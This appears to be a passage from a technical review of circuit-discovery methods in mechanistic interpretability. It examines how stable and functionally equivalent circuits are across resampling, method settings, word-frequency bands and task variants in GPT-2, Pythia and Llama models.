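| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
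| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

When the comparison is limited to the five rows that all three tests cover, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism persists when the prompts change, but fresh datasets contain sampling noise too.

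According to statistical theory, two bootstrap circuits should differ about as much as two circuits from fresh datasets of the same size. If an edge's score has variance σ² across prompts, its average over *N* fresh prompts has variance σ²/*N*. Its average over *N* prompts drawn with replacement from a fixed set of *N* has almost the same variance around that set's own average, which is why the bootstrap works.

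Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.66 in the bootstrap runs and 0.15 in the runs on fresh data. Resampling a dataset should leave the average error roughly unchanged, so the two sets of runs probably also differed in the kind of prompts, the dataset size, or the circuit size. Any of these could change the overlap too, which makes the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 weak evidence about sampling noise.

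The same problem affects Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that circuits are less stable in the larger Llama models than in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, stability under the bootstrap is 0.67 for GPT-2 small and 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B, but with fresh data it is 0.88 and 0.86.

### A proposed minimum of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report stability. They propose calling a circuit stable only if the mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and stress that the figure is tentative.

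Only one of their own eight bootstrap results passes, the one for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where every resample gave the same circuit. When they compared eight settings of the method on that model and task, seven returned a circuit with a single edge. Such a circuit can score 1.00 because one edge ranks far above the rest, so the score is little evidence of how the model handles agreement. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, the most studied in the field, score 0.67 and fail.

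A fixed minimum overlap is also harder for small circuits to meet. Two 7-edge circuits that differ by one edge overlap by 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the minimum. Two 20-edge circuits can differ by two edges and still score 0.82, and two 200-edge circuits can differ by 22 edges and still meet the minimum. Most of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the Llama models on the indirect-object task had between 3 and 12 edges, so in many cases a difference of one edge decided whether a pair met the minimum.

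Using more prompts usually raises the overlap between circuits, even when the network and method stay the same, so the number of prompts matters more than the number of resamples. Reports of stability should therefore include the number of prompts, the size of the circuit and the overlap expected by chance.

### Other methods and coarser units

The gradient shortcut is only one source of variation. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for circuits in vision transformers that classify images, and tested edges by actual patching. For each class, they took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly and made a corrupted copy of each by cutting out the object and filling the gap with plausible background. They then went through the edges one at a time, as ACDC does, and removed those that hardly affected the score of the correct class.

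Circuits for the same class from different samples of images overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of equal size would share 75% to 89% of their edges. One of the models kept nearly all of its accuracy with fewer than 10% of its edges, and random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.05. Circuits for the same class also overlapped clearly more than circuits for different classes. This is a stricter comparison than one with random edges, because circuits for different classes also share the edges that the model uses for every image.

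Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to redundancy, where several overlapping sets of edges can perform the same function. That may be right, but sequential pruning could produce the same pattern. Each removal changes the network in which the method tests the next edge, so a small difference between samples early in the search can change which edges remain.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, software that checks circuits for stability as well as faithfulness. They report that three gradient methods, including EAP-IG, "produce highly stable circuits across data resamples", which seems to contradict Méloux and colleagues.

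The two groups may be counting different things. CircuitKIT's shared format stores scores for components or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compare edges. Stability figures for components and edges are not interchangeable, because a head can stay in the circuit while all the edges around it change. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs but 32,491 edges. In the extreme case, two random sets of 1,000 edges have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.016, yet each set touches practically all 156 components, so their component lists match almost perfectly.

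### A score that follows each step

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variation. Resampling variance appears when researchers draw new prompts from the same source, and rephrasing variance appears when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness differs from prompt to prompt.

They trace part of the resampling variance to the formula behind EAP-IG. The method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *T* small steps. Let *a_t* be an activation at step *t* and *g_t* the gradient of the output measure with respect to it. EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient:

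$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_T - a_0)\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t$$

This treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. The replacement that Wu and colleagues propose, called CEAP, weights each gradient by the change that took place during that step:

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t\,(a_{t+1} - a_t)$$

Suppose there are two steps. The activation on one edge goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to 1, while the gradient is 5 in the first step and 1 in the second. The edge's contribution to the output is 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 3 = 3. On a second edge, the activation rises evenly from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 2, and both methods correctly give 2. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although patching the second would change the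 output more.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP never makes this mistake but EAP-IG can. A transformer's residual stream is such a sum, but later layers process it in ways that are not additive, so the theorem supports CEAP but doesn't guarantee correct rankings in a whole network.

Wu and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia on the same three tasks that Méloux and colleagues used. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit on each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful. Four runs are enough to compare two methods on the same data, but they give only a rough estimate of how much either method's circuits vary. The higher overlap also shows that some of the instability comes from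 the estimator rather than the model.

### One task, several circuits

Wu and colleagues measured resampling variance separately for each sentence template because they had found that circuits depended heavily on the template. They took 1,000 prompts covering all the templates for a task, found a circuit for each prompt, and compared every pair of circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks.

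This differs sharply from the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues report under paraphrasing, but they averaged the scores over a whole dataset before selecting edges, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. Two datasets that mix several templates can give similar averages even if no two templates share a circuit.

Mixing templates can also increase the variation between resamples. If a dataset has 100 prompts drawn at random from 15 templates, each template supplies 6.7 prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. One resample may contain twice as many prompts from a given template as another, and its average scores will shift towards that template's circuit. Drawing a fixed number of prompts from each template would remove this source of variation.

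The templates for subject–verb agreement differ in structure as well as wording. In some, the noun that changes between the clean and corrupted prompt is the last word before the verb. In others, a phrase with a second noun comes between them, so the model has to match the verb's number to the first noun rather than the nearer one. The model could plausibly use different edges for these two problems, even though linguists describe both as agreement.

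Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers may never find a circuit that covers a whole task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways and each phrasing may use its own circuit. In one case, they took a circuit that favoured plural verbs from one sentence and patched it in another, and the model came to favour singular verbs instead. The ICML conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls a comprehensive circuit "impossible", while the preprint says finding one "may be challenging". The preprint's wording fits the evidence better, because if 30 agreement templates fall into only two groups, a few circuits might cover most of the sentences people actually write.

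They also tested whether models trained to have few non-zero weights use one circuit for all templates. In these models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of non-zero weights fell. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, and for one of the two coding tasks the two kinds of overlap reached similar levels. Overlap may therefore have risen only because circuits in a smaller network are drawn from fewer edges.

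Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to build agreement across wordings into the discovery method. For several paraphrases of each prompt, they compute how the model's loss responds to small changes in its weights, and average the results. They then find the few directions that explain most of these averages within each layer, and rank heads and MLPs by how much they contribute to those directions. The method needs no corrupted prompts, and on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. But averaging suppresses differences between paraphrases. If the model used separate circuits for two wordings, the method could return a stable mixture of both, and high overlap between runs would not reveal this.

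### When a faithful circuit scores badly

Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where *Q* is the change in the output measure when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one. A perfect circuit scores 0. On one agreement sentence, a circuit with 31 edges scored 0.27, while a larger circuit for the same sentence scored about 80.

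Such extreme values occur when the denominator, the change in the full model's output, is small. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is 0.20 and *U* is 20. If, on another prompt, the model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.30, the gap is still 0.20, but *U* is only 0.4. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern across templates and circuit sizes. It persisted when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over unlike prompts doesn't explain it.

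A second effect makes the scores worse on prompts where the model responds weakly. As the response gets stronger, the contributions of the most important edges grow more than those of minor edges. When the response is weak, minor edges therefore hold a larger share of the total, and a circuit of fixed size leaves out more of that total. A study that averages *U* over prompts may report large swings in faithfulness that come from a few prompts where the model barely responds.

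### Changing the settings

The tests so far changed the prompts but not the method's settings. Méloux and colleagues also ran seven versions of the method, each with different settings, on the same data with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They compared each resulting circuit with the "median" circuit, the most central of the seven.

On Greater-Than, summing scores and replacing activations with their averages produced the median circuit, which had 28 edges. Taking the median score and using activations from corrupted prompts produced a 10-edge circuit that shared three edges with it, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains only part of the low overlap, since a 10-edge circuit inside the larger one would have scored 0.36. On the indirect-object task, one pair of circuits with 6 and 9 edges shared a single edge. Circuits for subject–verb agreement varied less across these choices, with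 no overlap below 0.53.

The circuits found also depend on how strongly the prompts are corrupted. In another test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token representations, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2.

They also collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying the resampling, scoring, intervention and pruning together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits. The methods clearly don't choose at random, since more than 98% of the edges were in none of the circuits, but they agreed on very few of the 464 that remained. A caption in the paper says 7 edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, while the accompanying list shows only 4, with a fifth at 79.7%.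 The list has 42 edges that appeared in more than half of the circuits, so a consensus circuit would have 42 edges with a cut-off of 50% and about 4 with a cut-off of 80%.

These 330 circuits differ in both data and method, so they are not repeats under different seeds. The frequencies don't show how much of the variation comes from each.

### A grid of defensible analyses

In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Mahale varies the choices in combination to separate their effects. The study covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, identifying indirect objects. It varies the discovery objective, type of ablation, corrupted prompts, output measure, cut-off, prompt variant and seed, and takes every option from published software. Mahale registered the plan and the decision rules before running the main experiment.

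One discovery objective crashed in every run, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the chosen cut-off in 8,279 of these, so the results, including the median overlap of 4%, come from the other 7,561.

Mahale also asked whether the differences would matter to someone who reads only the conclusion. The question was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour sits (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common statement, produced by 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is in early layers and widely distributed. The next most common, produced by 28%, was that it is in late layers and sparse.

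The table shows how often statements still differed when both analyses in a pair used the same option for one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still differ | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – |
| Output measure | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Cut-off | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Corrupted prompt | 70.9% | 2.2 |
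| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The seed in this study selects which prompts the analysis uses. Using the same seed in every analysis would remove almost none of the disagreement. Standardizing the output measure would remove far more, but most pairs would still conflict.

The small reduction in the last row means only that no seed makes particular statements more likely. It does not show that the statements are stable across seeds. If every analysis picked its statement at random, two analyses with the same seed would disagree as often as any other two, so fixing the seed would not reduce disagreement, yet changing the seed would usually change the statement. Testing seed stability requires comparing analyses that differ only in the seed.

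The missing combinations probably also affect the rates in the table. The cut-off rule rejected 13 of the 3,960 analyses that used one output measure and 78% of those that used another. As a result, 52% of the surviving circuits come from the first measure, instead of the planned 25%. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it when the preprint appeared.

### How pooling reversed a comparison

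Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Over all pairs, statements from discovered circuits differed more often than those from random sets (73.2% vs. 67.7% of cases). When both members of a pair were the same size, statements from discovered circuits differed less often (27.5% vs. 42.3%).

This result comes from how the program writes its statements. Random sets of 1,000 or more edges, which make up 45% of the total, touch all 156 components, so they all yield the same statement. Discovered circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges concentrate on particular layers, so their statements can differ on which layers matter.

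The pooled figure mostly reflects pairs of circuits that differ in size. The first and last rows below are Mahale's results, and the middle row is calculated from those results and the number of circuits at each size.

| Pairs compared | Share of all pairs | Discovered circuits differ | Random sets differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 21% | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Different sizes | 79% | 85% | 74% |
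| All | 100% | 73.2% | 67.7% |

Mahale treats the comparison at equal size as the fair one and concludes that discovered circuits carry information. This holds for small circuits. At 10 edges, the statements differ in 45% of discovered pairs and 73% of random pairs, and they also differ less often for discovered pairs at every other size up to 200. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random sets agree more, for the trivial reason just given, and at 5,000 and above neither kind ever disagrees. The 27.5% figure averages very different cases, since about 53% of the same-size pairs have 10 edges and 36% have 10,000, where every circuit yields the same statement.

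Circuit size doesn't explain all the disagreement between analyses. Mahale compared circuits of equal size, using a statement that covered only the layers. In 27% of pairs, the two analyses still gave different locations for the behaviour.

### How much of the grid five seeds cover

A typical stability claim rests on one combination of settings and a few seeds. Mahale's grid contains 3,168 combinations of settings, each run with five seeds, for a total of 15,840 analyses. A researcher who ran all five seeds on one combination would cover five of those analyses. If all five circuits matched, the result would show that the circuit found with those settings doesn't depend on which prompts the seed selects from the prompt source. It wouldn't show whether the circuit changes with another output measure, the choice that had the largest effect in the grid, or with sentence templates that the source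 doesn't contain.

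## Different circuits that do the same job

When two circuits for the same task share few edges, the network may have two mechanisms for the task, or one of the circuits may be wrong. The network may also have redundant connections, and each run may have kept a different subset of them.

### Two routes to one answer

Suppose a name can reach the output through either head P or head Q alone. A pruning method removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than 0.001, and it tests the edge from P first. On one sample of prompts, removing that edge changes the output by 0.0009, so the method removes it and must then keep the edge from Q. On another sample the change is 0.0011, so the method keeps the edge from P and can then remove the one from Q. The two results have no edge in common, but both reproduce the behaviour, and the method was applied correctly both times.

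A larger circuit would probably mix replaceable and irreplaceable edges. Suppose a behaviour needs 20 edges that have no substitute and 20 further steps, each of which can use any one of *m* edges. There are then *m*²⁰ minimal circuits, each with 40 edges. Two runs that choose among the options at random share 20 + 20/*m* edges on average.

| Options per step | Minimal circuits | Expected shared edges | Approximate *J* |
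|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 million | 30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 95 trillion | 24 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 10²⁶ | 21 | 0.36 |

Circuits that give the same outputs on the same inputs form an equivalence class. In practice, researchers treat circuits as equivalent if they score about equally well, which is a much looser standard. Two circuits with 90% accuracy can meet it even if they fail on entirely different prompts, in which case exactly one is right on 20% of prompts.

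If many circuits do the same job, a network's circuit is not identifiable. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate. Makou and colleagues report that Méloux's team trained small MLPs on Boolean functions and found several circuits with zero error, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the internal states of one network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

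The case against judging circuits by their overlap goes back to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which argued that researchers should compare how faithful circuits are. The paper compared circuits from different discovery methods, but the point also applies to repeated runs. Circuits with high overlap can also behave differently. If a 100-edge circuit loses the one edge through which everything passes, it still has an overlap of 0.99 with the intact circuit but no longer works.

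The same problem arose in genomics twenty years ago. Several studies had published lists of genes that predicted survival in breast cancer, but the lists barely overlapped. Ein-Dor and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, reanalysed one dataset with one method and found that the list depended strongly on which patients they used to select the genes. Many genes correlated with survival almost equally well, so small fluctuations changed which ones were selected, and many different lists predicted survival equally well. In a 2006 paper, Ein-Dor and colleagues estimated that it would take data from several thousand patients for two lists to typically share half their genes. The comparison with circuits is limited because a circuit is supposed to show what causes a behaviour, while a gene list can predict survival without showing what causes the disease.

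### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues looked for equivalent circuits in trained language models by testing whether a model uses different circuits to copy rare and common words. In each prompt, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and has to predict the target. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on counts in the models' training text. Each band has 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition draws from all four bands in proportion to frequency.

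Running ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits. Each model had one pruning cut-off, chosen on the mixed condition, so tuning could not create differences between bands. Every circuit outperformed 100 random edge sets of the same size.

The table shows the mean overlap between circuits from the same band and between circuits from different bands. It also shows the circuits' accuracy on prompts from their own band and from other bands.

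| Model | *J*, same band | *J*, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlap by about 0.37, and two circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.385. A researcher who extracted one circuit per band would see only the first figure and might mistakenly report that the model handles rare and common words differently. Same-band overlap exceeds cross-band overlap by 0.013 to 0.032, and the confidence interval for this gap excludes zero in every model. Word frequency therefore affects which edges ACDC keeps, but much less than an ordinary repeat does. The circuits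 also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization".

Removing only one circuit from the model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. If the model had two complete and separate copying circuits, removing one should have left the other working. The interchangeable circuits therefore probably share edges that the model cannot replace, like the 20 fixed edges in the invented example. Makou and colleagues say they have not shown that the models contain several independent routes, and that researchers would have to ablate several circuits together to find out.

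### The shared core and the edges around it

Makou and colleagues call the edges that appear in all five conditions the universal core. The core alone recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. In the four larger models, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit.

The invented example suggests why the two cores differ so much. With two options per step, all five runs pick the same edge for a given step only one time in sixteen, so the strict core lacks almost all of the replaceable steps. But at least three of the five runs always pick the same edge, so the majority core is complete. With five equally likely options, three or more runs would agree on only 29% of the steps, and the majority core would fail too. The majority core works in the Pythia models, which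 suggests that the essential steps have few options, or that ACDC usually selects the same one.

The edges found in only one condition seem to have been selected by chance. An edge that the model really used for only one band should appear in all three draws from that band, but only 1% to 2% of these edges do, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges in the universal core. Most of the heads known from earlier work on copying are in the core. In Pythia-1.4b, the core includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the word being copied.

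Another experiment added "band-specific" edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, the gain was 0.756 on the band the edges came from and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio was 81%, in Pythia-70m. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and reports elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. But in all five models the gain equals, to two decimals, the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. These results are consistent if the experiment added every edge outside the core, including the many that several conditions share. The ratio would then be another measure of how well whole circuits transfer, not separate evidence about edges unique to one band.

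A small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remains on the circuit's own band in every model. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, because it disappears when they ablate with zeros. This is weak evidence for the three largest models, because with zeros the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, leaving almost no gain to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, although it was not significant. Word frequency may therefore still have a small effect on the mechanism.

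The averages also don't show that transfer depends on direction. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two low-frequency bands scored 92.1% on high-frequency prompts, but circuits from the high-frequency bands scored only 71.7% on low-frequency prompts. The low-frequency circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the high-frequency circuits, which probably explains why they transfer better.

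The universal core's faithfulness score ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models on the strict test, and from 0.51 to 0.99 on the lenient one. The lenient test keeps unselected edges from the same components, which puts back many of the alternatives that pruning removed. This can make an incomplete circuit look complete, so a researcher who used only the lenient test would not notice that the core lacks essential steps.

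Makou and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the circuits. They patched the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. However, these results are for the layer where the swap worked best, which is near the end of the network in most of the models. The stream may already contain the answer by then, in which case a successful swap would be little evidence of how the model found it.

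In a second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, circuits from different bands again overlapped about as much as repeats from one band, and they lost at most 1.9 points on other bands. Low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference in direction reversed in four of the five models, which supports the idea that this difference depends on circuit size. All the agreement prompts had the same structure, with a second noun between the subject and the verb. Wu and colleagues found separate groups of circuits for agreement only when they compared different sentence templates, so the two studies do not conflict.

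### A control with two known mechanisms

Circuits might also transfer well because the test cannot detect differences between them. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorized answers, while ablating the MLPs in those layers did the opposite. The two rules therefore relied on different parts of these networks.

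The researchers then ran the same discovery procedure on those six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between draws. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from circuit size alone. Their accuracy on the other rule was 0.577, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the scoring compares only the two rules' answers.

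The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist. But these two are about as separate as mechanisms can be, with one in the attention heads and the other in the MLPs, so the control does not show that the procedure would detect a subtle difference inside a large pretrained model.

### Different edges, similar steering vectors

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between structure and function in a graph over autoencoder features. They draw an edge between features in successive autoencoder layers if both features are active on the same prompt and their decoder directions are at least roughly aligned. They keep up to 30 edges that occur more often on prompts that show the unwanted behaviour than on contrasting prompts. To suppress the behaviour, they average the decoder directions of all the features these edges touch in each layer,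 and subtract a multiple of that average from the model's activations.

They redrew the example prompts with two seeds on the model Gemma-2-2B. The language model and the autoencoders stayed the same.

| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| *J* of edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| *J* of features | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine of steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in the behaviour | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

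Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the high cosines to the averaging, whose result depends little on exactly which edges enter the graph. If all the decoder directions were perpendicular, two averages of *k* directions with *m* in common would have a cosine of *m*/*k*. The feature overlaps in the table correspond to shared fractions (*m*/*k*) of 92% for toxicity and 77% for sycophancy. The toxicity cosine is about what the shared features alone would produce, but the sycophancy cosine is well above that level, so the sycophancy features that changed between seeds must point in similar directions to those they replaced.

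Agreement between the new draws and the original prompts was lower. The edge overlap was 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy, and the cosines were 0.83 and 0.77, respectively.

Similar reductions in the behaviour are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, at least for toxicity. In a separate test on that model, the full method reduced toxicity by 0.075, and a version with a random projection in place of the trained autoencoder still reduced it by 0.062. On sycophancy, the random version produced no usable result, so matching effects are more informative there. Saadatinia and colleagues say that their edges only approximate causal influence, so this graph is a weaker structure than a circuit whose edges come from patching.

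### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

In other cases, circuits do not transfer between variants of what people would call one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the length, syntax or kind of words. For example, one variant of the indirect-object task has three people instead of two, and another replaces the names with single letters. They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts per variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

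They then tested each circuit on the other variant in its pair. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor. They set the floor for each variant by resampling its test prompts and comparing the resulting scores. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

| Outcome | Pairs | Median *J* |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
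| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Noise in the test prompts can't explain the seven pairs in the last row. If 2.5% of transfers failed by chance, independently in each direction, we would expect only about 0.1 of the 136 pairs to fail in both. But the floor holds each circuit fixed, so it leaves out the variation from rediscovering the circuit on new prompts. Repeating the discovery within each variant, as Makou and colleagues did within each band, would show how much of the shortfall comes from this variation.

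The clearest pattern is in entity binding, where the prompt lists objects and boxes and the model has to output what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while circuits for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 0.41. The first-position circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 on first-position prompts and 0.27 on eighth-position prompts. An unlucky run probably doesn't explain these differences, because overlap and transfer both weakened as the positions moved apart.

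A one-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4b could count as a one-way transfer under the same rule, since the low-frequency circuits transferred better than the high-frequency ones.

A circuit can transfer to new prompts because it contains two mechanisms side by side, so successful transfer in both directions does not prove that there is only one. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and ran circuit discovery once on Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found for each task alone. Those separate circuits were nearly useless on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both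 separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one and 55% only in the entity-binding one.

### Agreement on single examples

Mahale offers the most direct challenge to the idea of an equivalence class. If discovery draws from a set of interchangeable circuits, they should give the same answers to the same questions. Across the grid of analyses, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. But circuits also agree by chance, and more often the further their accuracy is from one half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

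$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad A_{\text{chance}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here *A* is the observed agreement, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two circuits' accuracies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance. Mahale reports a kappa of 0.0146, which means chance accounts for 59.7 of the 60.3 percentage points of observed agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

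For two circuits with the same error rate *e*, the formula simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{s - e}{1 - e}$$

where *s* is the share of one circuit's errors that the other also makes. This is Kuncheva's index applied to sets of errors in place of sets of edges. If two circuits are each wrong on 5% of examples and kappa is 0.03, they share about 8% of their errors.

Many circuits in the grid can barely do the task. A third of them have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits are right on 51% of examples. That is no better than guessing if a circuit is scored on which of the two names it ranks higher, as is usual for this task. More than half of the circuits qualified on comprehensiveness, an output measure that usually means how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. A circuit can pass that test without being able to do the task on its own, so near-zero kappa between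 such circuits is not evidence about circuits that do the same job.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy rises to 95% among the largest circuits and kappa never exceeds 0.047 at any size. But Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small itself gets 99.3% of these sentences right, so most of a circuit's errors arise because the circuit leaves out edges and the ablation replaces their signals with others. In Mahale's grid, the type of ablation also differs between analyses. Two circuits could therefore contain the same main mechanism and still fail on different sentences. A useful baseline would be the kappa of a single circuit tested twice with different replacement activations, since we should not expect two different circuits to agree more than that.

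The kappa value also depends on which examples the circuits share. The seed and the prompt variant both change the prompts in this grid, and the preprint does not say whether Mahale scored all the circuits on one common set. If not, most pairs of circuits would have been scored on different prompts, and kappa would be close to zero regardless of how the circuits behaved.

Makou and colleagues measured agreement in the same way and found that pairs of copying circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. These circuits are far more accurate than the ones that agreed on 60%, so they would also agree more often by chance. At the accuracies in the table above, chance agreement would be about 77% in Pythia-1.4b and 91% in Pythia-410m. If the lowest and highest agreement belong to those two models, kappa is roughly 0.03 in Pythia-1.4b and 0.2 in Pythia-410m, though rounding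 in the published figures could move these estimates by 0.1 or more. The estimates suggest that the copying circuits are similarly accurate but differ much more in which examples they get right.

### How far the findings conflict

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | What differed between the circuits | *J* | Result of the functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues, copying | Word frequency | 0.37–0.76 | Accuracy 1 to 3 points lower on other bands |
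| Makou and colleagues, control | The rule the model must follow | 0.21 | Accuracy near guessing on the other rule |
| Rai and colleagues | Length, syntax or kind of words | Medians of 0.45–0.55 | 43 of 136 pairs transfer in both directions |
| Mahale | Settings of the method, and prompts | Median of 0.04 | Kappa of 0.015 |

Across studies, higher overlap between circuits does not predict better transfer. Circuits in Pythia-1.4b transfer well on average at an overlap of 0.37, while the seven pairs that fail to transfer in either direction have a median overlap of 0.45. Within the study by Rai and colleagues, pairs that transfer in both directions overlap no more than pairs that transfer in only one.

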